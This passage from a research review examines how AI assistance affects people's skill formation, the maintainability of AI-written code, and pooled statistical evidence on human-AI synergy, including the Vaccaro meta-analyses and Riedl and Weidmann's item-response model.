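The ChatGPT group did much better work but did not show more knowledge on the test. However, the test does not show that ChatGPT made people learn less. Each participant did two randomly assigned tasks, and those assigned the coding task did no better on the coding question than those who were not, with or without ChatGPT. If doing the task by hand didn't help people answer the question, their answers could hardly show that ChatGPT had prevented learning. BCG (2024) also notes that nobody had told the participants to expect a test.

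The experiment did affect how people judged ChatGPT. Afterwards, both groups estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer each of seven questions correctly. On the four it could not answer, the ChatGPT group's estimates were 5 to 10 points higher than the control group's. Practice with the assistant had therefore made it harder for people to judge when to rely on it.

### Programmers learning a new library

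*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) used a longer test, designed to measure what people learned from the task. Its 52 participants programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a GPT-4o chatbot that saw their code and could write complete solutions. Immediately afterwards, all participants took a 14-question quiz without AI.

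According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the chatbot group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The chatbot group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. But everyone in that group completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without the chatbot ran out of time.

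People without the chatbot ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for people who had it. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. This suggests that people learned by fixing their own errors, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned this part of the analysis.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users into six groups:

| How people used the chatbot | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
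|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without the chatbot, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The 86% also comes from only two people. Slowing down did not seem to be enough to protect learning, since people who retyped the chatbot's code by hand scored about the same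 as those who pasted it.

Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of skill with agents, which need less from the user. But their experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately after the task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the experiment does not establish a lasting loss of skill or show that engagement explains the differences in scores.

### Fastest to build, last to repair

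Researchers can test whether asking for explanations helps by requiring it of a randomly chosen group. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) did this with 78 novices, who had up to 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling web app. One group worked by hand. Another had unrestricted use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a code editor. The third had the same model, but the editor blocked its code until a second model accepted the participant's explanation of how the code worked.

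Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away and planted a bug in each participant's app that made newly added courses vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Average score of the app | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| People who fixed the bug without AI | 69% | 23% | 62% |

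Unrestricted AI ranked first for both speed and quality in the first part but last in the repair test, so an evaluation of the first part alone would have missed the repair result.

The comparison with people who worked by hand is not entirely fair, because they had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out. They probably had less code to search, and they had written all of it. The two AI groups are easier to compare because both had finished similar apps. The 38-point difference between them has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 63 points, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

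Part of the benefit may come from spending 16 more minutes with the code. Unrestricted users might have done as well if they had used the time they saved to read what the model had written. The repair test also came immediately after the building session, so the ranking could be different a week later.

### Days and weeks later

Another randomised experiment, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), gave some of its 354 participants GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. The model already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". Those given GPT-5 did worse on the last three problems than people who had worked alone, and gave up more readily. This may partly reflect temporary annoyance at losing the assistant rather than weaker arithmetic.

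Only a few studies have tested people after a longer delay, and their results conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which AI raised later unaided performance by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In another experiment it describes, by Barcaui, people who had used AI scored 11 points lower after 45 days. Evaluators therefore should not assume that help now means less skill later.

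The best-known evidence from experienced professionals is about colonoscopy. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the study was not randomised, that it covered only 19 doctors, and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Other measures, such as the number of adenomas found per procedure, did not fall significantly. The result is a reason to run a trial, but weak evidence that the doctors lost skill.

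### Code that someone else has to change

A person can forget how a program works without making it any worse for the next developer. *Echoes of AI* tested the code itself. In late 2024, volunteers, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some of them with AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 other developers to extend one of these solutions without AI. They did not detect a difference:

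| | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who extended it | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to understand. CodeScene, which sells it, employs the study's lead author. The 37-minute difference is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. About half of the participants in the whole study took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The researchers wanted 128 developers for this part but had 75, enough to reliably detect only fairly large effects.

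Random assignment made the second developers comparable, but not the first. The first developers who used AI liked working with it, and fewer of them were advanced Java programmers. An additional analysis that adjusted for these differences found that code was healthier by a tiny margin, 0.10 points on a ten-point scale, when the first developer was a habitual AI user working with AI.

CodeHealth also does not penalise code for its length. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The two who added the most had the highest CodeHealth scores, but a later developer might still have to read more code, and a test with one small change is unlikely to reveal that extra work.

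Evidence over longer periods is less reassuring. *Echoes of AI* cites a 2026 study of 806 GitHub projects, which found that development became much faster after projects adopted the Cursor code editor, but the code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checks. More code normally brings more warnings, so the total can rise even if each line is as good as before. Reversal rates in company code can instead understate the harm, because they miss code that works but is hard to change.

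### When a lost skill matters

A natural objection to all the tests of unaided skill is that people will have the assistant when they need it, and few people regret being slow at long division, for example. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that evidence from earlier technologies generally weighs against lasting harm. In the repair experiment, a programmer with access to AI could have asked it to find the bug, and a current model would probably have succeeded. The 77% failure rate without AI therefore poorly predicts how many such bugs would remain in practice.

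The objection fails when people have to work without the assistant, for example during an outage or where an employer bans it for confidential data. It also fails when people are responsible for checking the assistant's work, because they cannot ask for help with a fault they have not noticed. With this in mind, Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test whether people could read code, understand its principles and find errors. They left out questions about writing code because an AI query can easily correct small mistakes. An evaluator could test checking more directly by asking people, a week later, to find errors planted in AI-written work.

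How much weight to give the later result depends on how often people will need the skill. In the repair experiment, unrestricted AI saved 16 minutes compared with required explanations but raised the failure rate by 38 points. If a failed repair costs an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes, the two kinds of assistance come out even when the chance of having to make such a repair without AI is:

16 / (0.38 × 480) ≈ 9%

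Unrestricted AI saves time on average below 9%, and requiring explanations saves time above it. This assumes that the gap in repair rates lasts until the bug appears, which only a delayed test could establish.

An evaluator should therefore report the session result and the later result separately, along with the length of the delay and whether people had AI for the later test. Sankaranarayanan instead subtracts the repair rate from the average app score, which gives 69.3 points of "epistemic debt" for unrestricted AI. That number is hard to interpret because the repair rate is a share of people, while the app score measures software. Separate results would let a company whose programmers must repair systems during outages choose the slower assistant, and someone building an app for a single weekend choose the faster one.

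## Pooled studies and statistical models of joint performance

A single experiment shows how one or two assistants affected certain people on certain tasks, and experiments on different tasks often have conflicting results. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies to look for patterns. Researchers can also use the individual answers within one study to estimate how much the person, the question and the assistant each contributed to performance.

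### One scale for 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) is the best-known meta-analysis of people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. They included only papers that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together, with enough detail to calculate how much people's results varied. That left 74 papers with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

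The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference by the standard deviation of the results. Apart from a correction for small samples, their measure is:

g = (average together − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

The gain compares the average score of people working with AI to that of people alone, and synergy compares it to the higher of the averages for people alone and the AI alone. Suppose people average 60 points alone, the AI 70, and the two together 66, with a standard deviation of 10. The gain is then (66 − 60)/10 = 0.6, and the synergy is (66 − 70)/10 = −0.4.

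The average gain was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and the average synergy was −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. These averages are poor predictors of results in any particular workplace, because almost 98% of the variation in synergy came from real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. The analysis also leaves out tasks that the person or the AI cannot do alone.

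### The stronger partner

Synergy depended on the kind of task, and even more on who was better at it:

| Comparisons | Average synergy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| People better than AI alone | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

Only 34 comparisons involved creating content, too few to rule out a true average of zero for those tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task was still statistically significant.

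One of the experiments shows the effect of relative strength especially well because it used the same design for different tasks. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

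That may be true, but part of the pattern would appear even without any difference in judgement. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. If people had ignored the AI, synergy would have been zero on the bird task and −18 points on the review task. A person who is better than the AI can rely on their own answers, while a person who is worse has to give most of them up.

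Where the AI was stronger than people, the average gain over people alone was 0.74 standard deviations, and the average synergy, measured against the AI alone, was −0.54. This implies that the AI led people by roughly 1.28 standard deviations and that people made up a little more than half of that gap with its help.

### Old systems and missing feedback

The search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so most of the systems were older sorting or prediction programs, not conversational assistants. The average may already have been changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

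The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had one session of 30 tasks with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants feedback on which answers were right.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, average synergy was −0.31. With both, it was 0.30, but from only 24 comparisons and with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback gives people a way to find out that the answer was wrong. However, none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues are right to call for experiments that do. People at work often get feedback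 late or never, so even a clear benefit in the laboratory might not carry over to the workplace.

### The update for generative AI

In October 2026, the team behind the 2024 meta-analysis published a new one limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the team plans to keep repeating the process as new studies appear.

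| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Average gain over working alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Average synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

The intervals for synergy overlap, so this is not good evidence that synergy has become worse, but it does show that the older result was not just a product of older AI. If results follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

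The new analysis includes studies that never tested the AI alone, which is why it has 1,955 comparisons for the gain but only 171 for synergy. The two averages therefore come from largely different experiments. Gains were also larger in smaller experiments, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it probably contains few tests of the leading models of late 2026.

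Both the gain and synergy were higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to tell whether dividing the work made a difference. Explanations, which had made no detectable difference in 2024, were now associated with larger gains. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide up the work may also differ in other ways.

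The AI agents may also have made errors. A second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but describe this as a sanity check.

### Ability minus difficulty

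A pooled average cannot show whether an assistant did well because it was helpful or because it had capable users and easy questions. *Item response models*, which are common in educational testing, separate these influences by estimating people's ability and questions' difficulty together. The simplest one is:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Arena uses the same formula for its votes, with two models in place of a person and a question. Someone who answers six out of ten hard questions correctly can receive a higher ability estimate than someone who answers eight out of ten easy ones correctly.

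Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, extend the model to people with an assistant. In slightly simplified notation, they replace "ability − difficulty" with:

alone: θ − β

with an assistant: κ + a − (β + γ)

Here θ is the person's ability without AI, β is the question's difficulty for people without AI, κ is the person's skill at working with AI, and a is the assistant's own contribution. The last term, γ, is the change in the question's difficulty when people have an assistant, since AI makes some questions much easier and barely changes the difficulty of others.

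Take an invented person with θ = 0 and κ = 0.5, and two assistants that contribute 1.2 and 0.7. A hard question has β = 1 and an easy one β = −2, and γ is −0.3 for both. With the stronger assistant, the hard question gives 0.5 + 1.2 − (1 − 0.3) = 1, or a 73% chance of a correct answer. The other results follow in the same way:

| | Hard question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 27% | 88% |
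| With the weaker assistant | 62% | 97% |
| With the stronger assistant | 73% | 98% |

The stronger assistant leads by 11 percentage points on the hard question and by 1 on the easy one, although its contribution is 0.5 units higher on both. A person with the same ability when working alone but with κ = −0.5 would have only a 50% chance of answering the hard question correctly with the stronger assistant.

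### Two assistants, 667 people

Riedl and Weidmann fitted this model to 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to 396 questions in ChatBench. After adjusting for differences among people and questions, they estimate that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B by 16.

These figures differ from those on the project page for an earlier version, where Riedl and Weidmann give gains of 29 and 23 points for the same number of people and describe GPT-4o as significantly better. In the November 2026 version, they find no clear advantage for either model because the two intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, and another estimate in the same version favours GPT-4o. It corrected more answers than it spoiled by an estimated margin of 20% of all answers, compared with 12.7% for Llama, and those intervals do not overlap.

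The paper calls the increases of 24 and 16 points "synergy", although they are gains over people working alone. It also reports that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which it puts at 71%. That is close to the model's letter-only score in ChatBench. In free-text answers, GPT-4o alone scored about 85%, higher than people using it.

The same choice weakens one of the main arguments that people did more than copy the AI's answers. Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved even on questions the AI "could not solve", but they identified those questions using the same kind of restricted score. The chatbot could probably answer many of them when it was free to show its working, as it was in the conversations.

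A further test avoids this problem by using the free-text scores. In cases where the person and the AI would each probably have been wrong alone, people with AI scored an estimated 4.6 points higher (interval 0.9 to 8.1) than if they had always taken the answer of whichever was more accurate. This is better evidence that conversations sometimes produce answers neither would have reached alone. However, the test covers only the hardest cases, and some of them may look harder than they are because the people who tried them were unlucky.

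The model also assumes that a person's skill with AI helps equally on every question. The researchers looked for people who gained unusually much on hard questions or on easy ones. They found no such pattern, but could reliably have detected one only if it accounted for at least 16% as much variation as people's overall differences in gain. A more flexible version let the value of each skill depend on the question. In that version, solo ability appeared to count for about half as much with AI as without it, and skill with AI appeared to help slightly more on questions the AI tends to get right. But this version predicted new answers only a little better, and the improvement could be due to chance.

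### Is working with AI a separate skill?

A model that gave each person two skills, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted answers clearly better than a model with one. The estimated correlation between the two skills was only 0.34, so the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. People with low solo ability gained the most, and the variation in ability between people shrank by 59%, partly because strong participants had little room to improve on multiple-choice questions.

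The skills may be less distinct than this suggests. Most of the solo estimates rest on three questions per person. Among participants who answered six, the correlation between the two skills rose to 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). Solo ability in one session correlated with solo ability in another at only 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98), so the 0.64 should be compared with 0.82 instead of 1, and the two intervals overlap. The two-skill model still predicted better in this group, which supports a real but probably modest difference between the skills.

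To find out what makes up the second skill, Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 read people's messages and rate them from 0 to 5 for *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and wants. Signs of it included giving the chatbot the information it needed, asking it to check an answer and pointing out its mistakes. People with higher ratings did better with AI. The link between their ratings and their accuracy when working alone was weaker and could be due to chance. When someone's messages on one question showed more theory of mind than usual for that person, the chatbot's replies to that question tended to be better.

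The evidence is limited. The extra benefit with AI was 0.65 units per rating point, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.26, and the interval includes zero under some other reasonable statistical settings. Messages also earned rating credit for "hello" and "thanks", and individual human raters hardly agreed about the same messages. GPT-4.1 also judged the quality of the chatbot's replies. The study did not assign people to take the chatbot's perspective, so it cannot show that teaching this would help. A simple trial could test this by training a random half of the participants to state what the chatbot does not know.

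### What an evaluator could do with the model

This method is appealing because it gives each assistant an adjusted score. Suppose one company tests its assistant with engineers and another tests a rival with first-year students on harder questions. The raw results are not comparable, but if some questions appear in both tests and everyone also answers a few alone, the model can adjust for differences in solo ability and question difficulty. Researchers could then add a new assistant to an existing ranking without repeating every earlier test.

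When each person uses only one assistant, the model can estimate only the sum κ + a, not each term separately. If everyone who used one assistant were one unit better at working with AI, and the assistant one unit worse, the predictions would be identical. Random assignment solved this problem in ChatBench. In the example of the two companies, the engineers' skill with AI would make their assistant look better. Having some people use both assistants would fix this and also show whether certain people do better with a certain assistant.

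The formula can also mislead because it lets the chance of a correct answer fall almost to zero. It gives someone whose ability is three units below a question's difficulty a 5% chance, although guessing among four options would give 25%. After three questions, the uncertainty about one person's solo ability is about as large as the typical difference between people, so an employer could not use these estimates to choose staff. Riedl and Weidmann therefore make no claims about individuals.

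So far, researchers have used the full model to rank only two assistants, both from 2024, on multiple-choice questions. In that case, randomly assigning people and comparing averages, as Chang and colleagues did, gives a fair comparison without the model. The model would be more useful for a large collection of tests with many assistants and overlapping questions, but no such collection exists yet. For tasks such as writing reports or software, it would also need to handle grades and time instead of right and wrong answers.

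### When the AI does better alone

When synergy is negative, it may be better to leave the decision to the AI. In the hotel review experiment, doing so would have avoided 4 errors per 100 reviews and saved the person's time. This is the better choice if all errors are equally serious, the AI has the information it needs, and it is as accurate in use as it was in the experiment.

Some errors are often more harmful than others. Suppose that in 100 reviews, the person corrects 10 of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules it 14 times, producing the 4-point loss. Not counting their time, the person's involvement is still worthwhile if the mistakes they correct are on average more than 1.4 times as harmful as the ones they add. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medical scans and bail decisions, where preventing a few disastrous errors can justify lower overall accuracy. An evaluator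 who uses this argument has to record which errors people catch, because an accuracy score counts all errors equally.

People may not catch the AI errors that matter. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,338 people saw an AI system's answer and an explanation before giving their own, and 283 worked alone. People with the AI did better overall than either people or the AI alone. But on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people who worked alone, by 11 to 14 points on average.

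Responsibility is a separate reason to keep a person involved. Patients and defendants may reasonably want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, and the law may require such a person. But a person who approves each decision without being able to spot the bad ones takes the blame and offers little protection. Someone can also take responsibility by choosing the system, checking a sample of its decisions and hearing appeals, without lowering accuracy in every case. This arrangement finds mistakes after the decision is made, so the case for checking decisions in advance is stronger where the harm is irreversible, if tests show that the check works.

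The person and the AI can also judge each case separately, with a fixed rule combining their answers. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, the majority is no more accurate than one judge. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than medical professionals or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. This method requires people to answer before they see the AI's answer, so it saves them no time and is worth using mainly where accuracy matters more than speed.
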